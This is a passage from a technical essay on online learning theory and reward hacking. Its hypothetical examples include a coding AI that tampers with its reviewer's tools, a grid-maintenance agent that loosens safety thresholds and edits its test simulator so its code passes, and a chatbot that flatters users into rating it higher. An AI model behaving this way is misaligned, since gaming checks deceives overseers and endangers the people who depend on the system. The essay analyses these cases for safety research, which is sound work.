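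Amir and colleagues also found that FTRL has a real advantage here over online mirror descent, a closely related method whose regret can be of order C divided by the gap between the two best options. With FTRL, a burst of fake clicks adds regret roughly proportional to the length of the burst, and then the learner recovers. A fixed wrong proxy keeps corrupting the feedback, so C keeps growing. In the honest-or-hack example, C is 11,000 after 10,000 rounds, and the bound of 2C is 22,000, which is useless because true regret can't exceed 10,000.

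Finally, if a fixed proxy ranks the truly best option first, average true regret goes to zero, however inaccurately the proxy scores the other options. This follows from reversing the argument for the floor. The learner's total probability on all other options is at most $R_T^{\text{proxy}}/\Delta$, so true regret is at most that number times the gap in true reward between the best and worst options.

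Suppose the hack in the example had a proxy score of 0.4 instead of 0.6. The proxy would still overrate it by 0.9, a large error. But the learner would now put the 589 rounds' worth of probability on the hack, and true regret would fall from about 9,400 to 589. In this case the no-regret property does protect the true reward.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that true reward can rise faster when the proxy scores a mediocre output too low. Their result is for policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning.

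### Designing rewards for a predictable learner

The change from 0.6 to 0.4 suggests a more optimistic view of no-regret learners. They reliably move towards whatever earns the most reward, so a designer can predict how they will respond to a reward and choose the reward accordingly.

*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) develops this idea in economics. In each round, a principal chooses a policy, an agent responds, and both then learn the state of the world. The two have different payoffs. In the paper's main example, a drug company designs clinical trials and a regulator decides which drugs to approve. The company wants its drugs approved regardless of quality, while the regulator wants to approve only the good ones.

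Suppose the company and the regulator both know that a third of drugs are good. The regulator would approve nothing without a trial, and a third of drugs with a fully revealing one. The company does best with a trial that recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug is as likely to be good as bad, which is just enough for the regulator to approve it, so it approves two thirds of drugs.

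In the repeated version, neither side knows the share of good drugs, and the drugs can come in any sequence. Camara and colleagues construct a strategy for the company and show that its average regret against the best fixed trial on a given list approaches zero. They assume that the regulator has low regret of a suitable kind and is no better informed than the company, and that the game meets some further conditions.

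Hannan consistency, which requires only that ordinary regret vanish, is too weak a condition on the regulator. Camara and colleagues show that for every strategy the company might adopt, there is a regulator that meets this condition, and a sequence of drugs, for which the company's average regret does not vanish. A regulator with private information can beat the best fixed response by enough that it can behave strangely and still meet the condition, for instance by using its information under some trials and ignoring it under others. Camara and colleagues therefore impose a stronger condition, based on "counterfactual internal regret", which requires the regulator to make full use of any information its behaviour reveals, including how it would have behaved under other trials.

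Even with a suitable learner, the designer still needs to know which behaviour to encourage. The company knows its own payoff and sees the state after each round, so it can calculate what every response was worth. A developer who could do that for every behaviour of an AI system would not need a proxy. In the honest-or-hack example, subtracting 0.2 from the hack's score solves the problem, but the developer has to know that the hack exists, recognise it whenever it occurs and judge that it is bad. The learner's predictability is useful only after the developer has done this work on the reward.

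The deduction also has to be large enough. If the developer deducts only 0.101, honest work's proxy reward is just 0.001 higher than the hack's. Over 10,000 rounds, the logit learner still chooses the hack about 4,850 times in expectation. Its proxy regret is below 5, but its true regret is about 4,850.

Economists run into the same problem with near-ties. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) reports that Camara and colleagues handle it by assuming "alignment", meaning roughly that when two actions differ little in value to the agent, they also differ little in value to the principal. Collina and colleagues consider this assumption restrictive and seldom true, and the hack clearly violates it.

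In some settings, Collina and colleagues can do without the assumption by choosing policies under which every alternative response is either clearly worse for the agent or nearly harmless to the principal. This works for linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of some outcome, such as 10 per cent of revenue. But a linear contract requires an outcome that the principal both cares about and can measure. They also give an example of another game in which no suitable policy exists.

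### How rare unhackable proxies are

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is safe to optimise by any method, without having to predict where the learner will go. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how much this asks of a proxy. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

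$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and a move that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. This proxy gives no points for the kitchen, but it never scores a worse set of rooms strictly above a better one.

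This changes if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the second proxy and is worth 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores only 0.5 on average, but is worth 1.5.

A pair of reward functions is unhackable if the two rank all the policies identically (they are equivalent) or if one of them gives every policy the same value (it is trivial). Skalse and colleagues prove that no other pairs are unhackable on any set of policies that contains an open set. A set is open if, from each policy in it, one can change its probabilities slightly in any direction and stay inside the set.

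The reason is easiest to see when there is a single choice to make. A policy is then a list of probabilities, and expected reward is a weighted sum of them. Unless a reward function is trivial, it therefore has one direction in which it rises fastest, and that direction is the same for every policy. If the two functions' directions differ, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other; otherwise, the functions are equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem for tasks with many states by comparing directions in a similar way.

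The theorem applies to the logit learner because the learner gives every option a positive probability, and the set of all such policies is open. The learner can produce any of these policies, given the right past totals. The theorem still applies if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, since Skalse and colleagues show that those sets contain open sets too.

For finite sets of policies, the original paper gave a more encouraging result, stating that every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as the set contains two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that the policies' visit counts must also not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less.

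Two policies always lie on a line. If the only choices are "always honest" and "always hack", a proxy must rank them correctly, reverse their order or tie them. With three policies that aren't on a line, a proxy can rank one correctly against the other two and tie those two. The robot's second proxy does this, ignoring some differences without reversing any.

A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering true reward, but a particular learner may never make such a switch. Suppose three options have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy scores of 1, 0.6 and 0. This proxy is hackable because the middle option scores 0.6 and is worth 0.5, while a mixture of 55 per cent of the first option and 45 per cent of the last scores 0.55 and is worth 0.55. But the best option also has the highest proxy score, so any no-regret learner's average true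 regret still vanishes. A logit learner would not lose true reward during learning either, since each round shifts probability towards options that rank higher on both scales.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments in which other researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

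Unhackability does not guarantee low true regret. The robot's second proxy gives two points for cleaning all three rooms and two points for cleaning all but the kitchen. A logit learner choosing among the eight possible sets of rooms would eventually split its probability equally between those two sets and lose half a point of true reward per round indefinitely. Another no-regret learner might never clean the kitchen.

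## What the comparison with the best fixed choice leaves out

Even when the proxy reward and the true reward agree, a Hannan-consistent learner can do badly, because low regret only means that it did about as well as the best fixed choice would have done.

### Payoffs that react to the learner

Suppose an AI system writes code for a company and a reviewer checks its work. In each round, the system can either work honestly, which includes repairing any damage to the reviewer's tools, or tamper with those tools to get its work through faster. A reviewer with damaged tools misses mistakes, so after a round of tampering, the next round's work is worth much less whichever option the system chooses.

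| Previous act | Honest work pays | Tampering pays |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Tampering | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The tools start out in order. Over 10,000 rounds, a system that always tampers earns 1.0 once and 0.3 in every later round, for a total of about 3,001. A system that is always honest earns 8,000, or about 0.5 more per round. Yet the tampering system has no regret, because regret is calculated with the payoff vectors held fixed, and on the vectors it faced, honest work would have earned only about 1,001.

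Tampering has a payoff 0.2 higher than honest work in every payoff vector, so a Hannan-consistent learner drifts to tampering just as it drifted to the hack. The logit learner with η = 84.9 is expected to work honestly in only about 295 rounds and to earn about 3,150. The system that is always honest has the highest possible regret, 2,000.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different comparison, which they called policy regret. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the payoff in round $t$ when the learner has chosen options $a_1$ to $a_t$. Policy regret is then

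$$\max_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(i,\dots,i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big].$$

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by choosing option $i$ from the start, with the world reacting to those choices. Ordinary regret instead uses $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},i)$, the payoff from choosing $i$ in round $t$ after the learner's actual earlier choices. The two agree when payoffs don't depend on earlier choices. When payoffs do depend on them, a learner can keep its ordinary regret low by repeating an act that ruins all later payoffs, because every alternative then looks equally bad.

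*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether vanishing policy regret implies vanishing ordinary regret. In the coding example it does not, because a system that is always honest has no policy regret but has an ordinary regret of 0.2 a round. No learner can make both vanish in this example, because a learner whose average ordinary regret goes to zero tampers in nearly every round, and its policy regret then approaches 0.5 a round.

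### When policy regret can vanish

No learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses only the first round. With two options, the learner must choose at least one of them first with probability one half or more. Suppose that choosing this option first leads to the worst payoff in every later round, whatever the learner does then, and that choosing the other first leads to the best. Expected policy regret over T rounds is then about T/2 or more, although ordinary regret is zero because later choices make no difference.

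The prospects are better if the world forgets. Suppose that payoffs depend only on the current choice and the previous $m$ choices. Arora and colleagues take any learner whose ordinary regret grows more slowly than T, even against an opponent who reacts, and slow it down. It picks an option, repeats it for a block of τ rounds, and then learns only from the block's average payoff. If ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), then for τ greater than $m$ the policy regret is at most

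$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The middle term covers the first $m$ rounds of each block, when payoffs still depend on the previous block. Longer blocks shrink this term but give the learner fewer blocks to learn from.

For EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, the best compromise gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. In the coding example, $m$ is 1 and the recommended block for 10,000 rounds is about 10 rounds long. An honest block averages 0.73 after a tampering block and 0.80 after an honest one. A tampering block averages 0.37 or 0.30, depending on the block before it. The slowed learner therefore gets higher rewards for honest blocks than for tampering ones. The guarantee is still weak over 10,000 rounds, with a regret bound of about 0.2 a round, but the bound falls to about 0.04 over a million rounds.

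The learner must judge tampering by the reward earned over a whole block of tampering. If it instead added up the reward tampering would have earned in each round of an honest block, it would credit tampering with 1.0 per round and repeat the original mistake. The bound also grows in proportion to $m+1$, so it becomes useless if the damage lasts for thousands of rounds.

Some stricter versions of ordinary regret do not help. Swap regret, for instance, compares the learner with one that used a fixed rule to replace each option with another, such as "work honestly whenever you would have tampered". Arora and colleagues note that this comparison also assumes the world would have reacted the same way to the replacements. Swap regret therefore needs the same correction, and the same block method works under the same assumption about memory.

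In the coding example, the payoffs were real value to the company. If they are instead a grader's scores, switching to policy regret can make things worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent lowers the outage count by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it edits the simulator so that its code still passes.

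Suppose that honest work scores 0.8, and that editing the simulator scores 0.6 but guarantees a score of 1.0 in the next round, whatever the agent does then. An agent that never edits has no ordinary regret, because editing would have earned less in every round given the scores it faced. Its policy regret is about 0.2 a round, because an agent that always edited would have averaged nearly 1.0. The same applies to a chatbot that could flatter its users into rating later answers more generously but doesn't. Policy regret takes into account how the learner's actions change later payoffs, so it is a sound standard only if the payoffs are still a sound measure after those changes.

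### Disasters that an average hides

A learner could lose a full point in each of 100 ruinous rounds, match the best option in the other 9,900, and still stay within the logit bound of 118 for 10,000 rounds. One point may also greatly understate the harm of a ruinous round. If a learner can lose a thousand points in such a round, $u_{\max}$ rises a thousandfold and the bound rises with it.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) have the learner maximise the product of its payoffs instead of the sum. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the chance of avoiding one in every round. Suppose a learner takes a 1 per cent risk in each of 100 rounds and none in the other 9,900, while a safe option was always available. Its regret on the sum is only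 1, or 0.0001 a round. But the product is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, so the learner has a 63 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

They therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows. A learner with more rounds planned has to be more careful from the start.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses "catastrophe" to mean any harm that cannot be repaired, such as a serious medical error or a car crash. A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner has no way to tell which is which, so it can't safely try an unknown action or safely ignore one.

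Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the learner with a better policy only in the states that the learner reaches. By this measure, a learner that has gone to Hell counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad. Policy regret includes the loss, but by the first-round argument, no learner can be guaranteed to avoid it. The learner therefore needs another source of information, because changing the definition of regret is not enough.

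### Asking a mentor

In both papers by Plaut and co-authors, the learner can ask what a mentor would do in the current situation. The aim is to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, then in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who never would. In their construction, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many sections, each with its own safe action. A learner that asks in one section learns nothing about the others. With 1,000 sections and an average risk of 1 in 4,000 from each wrong action, a learner that has asked in only a few sections guesses wrong in about 5,000 of 10,000 rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 29 per cent. With 10,000 sections, an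 average risk of 1 in 40,000 and a million rounds, the chance is about 4 in a million.

The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could master in ordinary online learning, where mistakes are never fatal. The learner applies Hedge, which is the logit rule, to candidate descriptions of the mentor's policy, and updates only in rounds when it asks the mentor. Before acting, it also looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take, and asks the mentor if it finds none. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and this check keeps the risk of each mistake small. Both total regret and the share of rounds with questions then go to zero.

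So a no-regret learner does contribute to safety here, but by learning what the mentor would do. It receives no reward, so a wrong proxy can't mislead it.

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In its definition of regret, the mentor and the learner start from the same state and then act separately, so a learner that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1. A catastrophe can lose the learner at most the reward of all the remaining rounds, so if the total risk goes to zero, average regret does too. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

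That exponent is close to 1 unless $n$ is small. Ignoring constants, the learner would ask about 32,000 questions in a million rounds with one dimension and about 534,000 with ten. The method also assumes that the learner sees the whole state and can measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has. Matching the mentor also helps little if the mentor is careless. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

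The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) relies less on imitation. It maximises reward most of the time and may outperform its mentors. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out assigning some probability to a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has, by its own estimate, little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below, and also at random times, less and less often, to learn what the mentors know.

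Over T steps, the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor in only about $T^{2/3}$ of them. Each comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so the agent could meet this bound even after causing a disaster. A separate safety theorem addresses such disasters. If a program of K bits can recognise an event, and L is at least $2^{K+C}$ for a fixed constant C, then the reward-maximising part of the agent will never be the first to trigger that event. This would cover catastrophic reward hacking if a short enough program can recognise it and no mentor does it first.

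Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required, and several terms in the performance bound grow with the square of L or faster. The agent avoids harmless novelties as well as harmful ones, which could stop it from achieving something that no mentor can. No computer can run the agent exactly, because the agent weighs every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, but they have not tested this yet.

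### When the options are poor

Regret also depends on which alternatives the comparison includes. Suppose driving gives a reward of 1 and taking the bus gives 0 for the first 5,000 mornings, and the rewards swap for the next 5,000. Always driving earns a total of 5,000, and so does always taking the bus. A commuter who earned 5,000 would have no regret relative to either fixed choice, but switching from the car to the bus after the first 5,000 mornings would have earned 10,000.

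Researchers can fix this by comparing the learner with every sequence that switches at most $s$ times. Arora and colleagues show that the block method also works for this comparison. With $s$ fixed and a bounded memory, policy regret is still of order $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The learner can also compete with rules that choose an option based on the situation. For 100 recognisable situations and two options, there are $2^{100}$ possible rules, but the logit bound for 10,000 rounds is only ten times the bound for two fixed options.

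None of this helps if every option is harmful. Suppose one option gives a reward of −0.6 in every round and the other gives −0.4, while leaving the system switched off would give 0. A system that always takes the second option does harm in every round, but its regret, swap regret and policy regret are all zero.

An obvious remedy is to add "do nothing" to the list of options. With three options and 10,000 rounds, the logit bound keeps the learner's average payoff from falling more than about 0.015 below that of doing nothing. This remedy assumes that someone can tell what payoff doing nothing would have produced, and that doing nothing is harmless, which it isn't for a system driving a car. It also assumes that payoffs don't depend on earlier actions. After a system has caused damage, doing nothing may have a very low payoff, so the fair comparison is with never having acted.

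Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, build that comparison into a formal definition. They object that a shortfall from the best possible result can't distinguish a mediocre outcome from a harmful one. Their "baseline value" is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the system. A system that falls below it does harm, but the harm may be as slight as a robot knocking over a vase. To measure how severe the harm is, they add an "orthogonal value", the expected true reward of a course of events unrelated to what people want. They define it using the probability distribution with the shortest description among those independent of the true reward.

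In the game Minecraft, for example, the baseline might be a city that players have built up over years and are still improving. The orthogonal value would be that of a world filled with random blocks or with nothing but air. Writing $V^{\varnothing}$ for the baseline and $V^{\perp}$ for the orthogonal value, performance V is catastrophic to degree κ if

$$V\le \kappa V^{\perp}+(1-\kappa)V^{\varnothing}.$$

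(The paper uses η for κ.) In Marklund and colleagues' small grid world, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A system that achieves 7 is catastrophic to degree 0.1, and one that achieves 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

Their earlier paper used the value of optimising an unrelated reward as the lower reference point. They replaced that reference point because it depended on what such an optimiser would achieve, which is far from obvious.

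The new definition gives developers a standard but not a learning rule that meets it, and they would have to estimate both reference values. It is also based on expected value, so it can hide rare disasters, as regret does. In the grid world, a 5 per cent chance of losing everything is catastrophic to the same degree, 0.05, as a certain loss of 5 per cent of the baseline.

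## When feedback can reveal the true reward

Suppose an AI system finds an odd way of doing its task. As in the honest-or-hack example, the grader gives the odd method 0.6 and honest work 0.5, but this time nobody is sure whether the odd method is a hack or a clever improvement.

| Option | Proxy reward | True reward in the "cheat" world | True reward in the "improvement" world |
|---|---|---|---|
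| Honest work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Odd method | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

The learner sees the same scores in both worlds, so under any rule it follows, the expected share of rounds in which it uses the odd method, p, is the same in both. In the cheat world, it loses an average of p per round compared with honest work. In the improvement world, it loses an average of 0.4(1 − p) per round compared with always using the odd method.

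A no-regret learner that learns from the proxy drives p towards 1, so its loss in the cheat world approaches 1.0 a round. Always working honestly loses 0.4 a round in the improvement world. The mixture with the smallest worst-case loss uses the odd method about 29 per cent of the time and loses 0.286 a round in either world. Its true regret grows in proportion to T and reaches 2,857 after 10,000 rounds. No learning rule can guarantee a lower regret in both worlds unless the feedback differs between them.

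### Opposite worlds with the same observations

Everitt and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. In their model, an agent moves between states. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ that turns the true reward into the observed one:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. There, the corruption function turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1. Regret in this model is the true reward the best policy would have collected from the same starting state, minus the true reward the agent collected. Like policy regret, it therefore counts the effect of early actions on later rewards.

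Their No Free Lunch theorem states that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$. These two changes cancel, so the observed rewards are the same in both worlds and the agent behaves the same way. If it collects a true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world, it collects $t-G$ in the mirror world.

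Let M and m be the most and the least true reward that any policy could collect in the original world. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror world is then t − m, and the agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to

$$(M-G)+\big((t-m)-(t-G)\big)=M-m.$$

At least one of the two regrets must be (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, so choosing the original world with the largest M − m proves the theorem.

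Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes. In one world, baking cakes is worth 1 and showering 0. In the other, the values are reversed. Over 10,000 steps, the robot's regrets in the two worlds add up to 10,000. Choosing by coin toss at every step gives an expected regret of 5,000 in each world, and no learning algorithm can get below 5,000 in both.

Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because allowing every possible corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem's practical use is to make designers state which errors they are ruling out.

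### Assuming that few states are corrupt

The errors in Everitt and colleagues' examples are large, so they assume that errors are rare rather than small. They assume that some states, such as a well-tested laboratory, are safe from corruption, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt.

They also make the environment easy. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least nine tenths have one of at least 0.1, and so on.

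Even then, two kinds of Bayesian agent can fail almost completely: one that maximises expected observed reward, and one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. For both, Everitt and colleagues construct a set of possible worlds in which worst-case average regret approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that limit is 0.99 per step, even if only two of the states are corrupt.

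In the construction, the agent explores and then settles on the state it considers best. In another world with the same observed rewards, that state has the lowest true reward, while the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. The agent can't tell these worlds apart. For the second agent, the result requires a prior that makes it favour one state after exploring, as almost all priors do. So an agent designed to use reward as evidence about what people want can still fail if that evidence isn't good enough.

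### Choosing at random among good scores

An agent that can't get better evidence can reduce its risk by optimising less. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, does this by choosing at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the highest. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

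When rewards are plentiful, the list contains about (1 − δ)|S| states or more, where |S| is the total number of states. At most q of them are corrupt, and the rest have a true reward of at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which keeps average regret at or below $1-(1-\sqrt{q/|S|})^2$. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06.

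A quantiliser is not a no-regret learner. With a threshold of 0.8, it may forgo up to a fifth of the available observed reward on every step, indefinitely. This also protects it, because the lower bound on true regret applies to learners that end up putting nearly all their weight on the action with the highest observed reward, and a quantiliser usually picks a different action.

The logit rule's randomness does not have the same effect as a quantiliser's. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a single corrupt one. The logit rule spreads its probability over actions, so the agent mostly ends up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser picks between the two states at random, so it reaches the good one half the time.

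They tested the agents in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, a few goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. These are the averages over 100 runs with four goal tiles, after a million steps. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its softmax version chooses actions by the logit rule.

| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
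|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser with δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantiliser's observed reward was almost the same as Q-learning's, but its true reward was far higher. Results varied a lot between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there. Random choice helps only when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. With only one goal tile, the same quantiliser's average true reward was 0.049.

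### Asking from somewhere else

Better feedback can remove the problem. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so a robot in the shower must rely on its short-circuited sensor. If it could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful, the faulty sensor would not affect the answer.

Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if, for every state, it can get feedback about that state either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. Feedback from a safe state is correct. Among more than 2q sources, at most q are wrong, so a majority vote is correct. The average regret of the Bayesian agent that pursues true reward then goes to zero.

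They suggest that careful human evaluations in a laboratory could meet this condition. Stories could too, because they can describe almost any situation from anywhere. Watching a person act may not be enough, because their actions mostly give information about nearby states.

The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it asks, not on what it asks about. This holds for a broken sensor in the shower, but not for a person who is wrong about showering no matter where the agent is when it asks.

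### Partial monitoring

Results from partial monitoring, a branch of online learning, show how quickly true regret can shrink with a given kind of feedback in problems without states. In each round, the learner picks an option and an opponent picks an outcome. One table lists the payoff for each combination of option and outcome, and another lists the signal. The learner knows both tables but observes only the signal.

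*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) showed that almost all games with two outcomes fall into four classes, and that a learner can be Hannan consistent on the hidden payoffs in every class but one. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification for all finite games. The figures below ignore constants and logarithms.

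| Class | Best achievable worst-case regret | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | order √T | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hard | order T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | order T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Whether the odd method is a cheat or an improvement might vary from task to task, so we can model the opponent as deciding this in each round. Both options give the same signal whatever the outcome, so the game is hopeless.

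Now add a third option, which is to inspect the odd method first, use it if it is an improvement and otherwise work honestly. If inspecting costs c, this option pays 0.5 − c when the method is a cheat and 0.9 − c when it is an improvement, and it always reveals which. The class of the game now depends on c:

- If inspecting is free, always inspecting is at least as good as anything else, and the game is trivial.
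- If it costs something but no more than 0.286, the game is easy.
- If it costs more than 0.286, the game is hard.

The threshold comes from the case where the learner most needs information, which is when the odd method and honest work do equally well on average. This happens when the odd method is an improvement in five sevenths of rounds. Both then average 0.5, while inspecting averages 0.786 − c, so inspecting is the best option if c is below 0.286.

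When inspecting lowers the payoff so much that it is never the best option, the learner has to give up payoff to learn anything. Inspecting k times adds regret of order k and gives an estimate with an error of about 1/√k, which can add regret of up to about T/√k over the whole run. The two sources of regret balance when k is about T^(2/3). Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a spam filter with the same structure. The filter can answer "don't know", which incurs a loss but gives it useful feedback. Its game changes from easy to hard when that loss exceeds one half.

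If the odd method is the same in every round, one reliable inspection settles the matter.

### What the signals must reveal

The line between hard and hopeless games is a condition called global observability. Let $\Phi_{c,i}$ be the signal that option $c$ gives under outcome $i$. Two options $a$ and $b$ are globally observable if some function $v$ satisfies

$$\sum_c v(c,\Phi_{c,i})=u_{a,i}-u_{b,i}\quad\text{for every outcome } i.$$

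A game is globally observable if, for every pair of neighbouring options $a$ and $b$, the signals of all the options together contain enough information to work out the difference in payoff between $a$ and $b$. Two options are neighbours, roughly, if the best choice can switch between them.

Without inspection, no such function exists for honest work and the odd method. The signals are the same whether the method is a cheat or an improvement, so the left-hand side is too, but the right-hand side is 1.0 in the first case and −0.4 in the second. With inspection, $v$ can be 1.0 when it reveals a cheat, −0.4 when it reveals an improvement, and zero for the other options. A learner that inspects only occasionally can scale these values up, as a bandit learner does with its losses.

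Easy games meet a stricter condition called local observability, which means the learner can compare two neighbouring options using only signals from options that are also best when those two tie for best. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) explain in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* that the reward the learner gives up to gain information in such games is at most proportional to its remaining uncertainty about which option is best.

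They also analyse a learning rule, information-directed sampling, which is close to the best possible in all four classes. In each round, it chooses the probabilities that minimise the squared estimated regret divided by the expected information gain. A logit learner that adds up proxy scores does not account for information, so it will gradually stop inspecting if inspecting scores less than 0.6.

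The theory requires the learner to know both tables in advance. For an AI system, this means someone must have already listed the possible behaviours and worked out how the signals relate to true reward. The classes therefore describe what is possible with a good understanding of the feedback, and a developer who lacks it may do worse.

### Human comparisons as random choice

A learner can get useful feedback without seeing its reward. Kirschner and colleagues consider a learner that picks two options each round, earns both rewards, and sees only a noisy measurement of the difference between those rewards. This game is easy, so regret of order √T is possible up to logarithms. Regret depends only on differences in reward, so estimates of those differences are enough.

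The human comparisons used to train reward models are feedback of this kind. The standard model of a rater's answers is the Bradley-Terry model. If outputs A and B have true rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the rater prefers A with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

This is the logit rule with two options and η = 1, so the rater is a random utility chooser whose payoffs are the true rewards. A rater who compares honest work with the odd method prefers honest work 73 per cent of the time if the method is a cheat, but only 40 per cent of the time if it is an improvement. If the method is the same in every comparison, a learner that collects 100 answers will mistake a cheat for an improvement, or an improvement for a cheat, less than once in a thousand times.

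The rater's randomness is useful here because a rater who always chose the better output would reveal which reward is higher but not by how much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar contrast when an observer tries to infer a learner's reward function by watching it learn. If the observer knows only that the learner is no-regret, it can identify the learner's preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing more. If the learner chooses by a form of the logit rule, the observer can estimate the whole reward function and bound the error.

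### Repairing a proxy

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, uses comparisons to correct a faulty proxy. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts with a proxy reward function and a reference policy, which might be an older system or a set of simple rules. It then repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
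2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and record what each does.
3. Ask raters to compare the recordings in pairs.
4. Fit a correction so that the original proxy plus the correction agrees with the answers.

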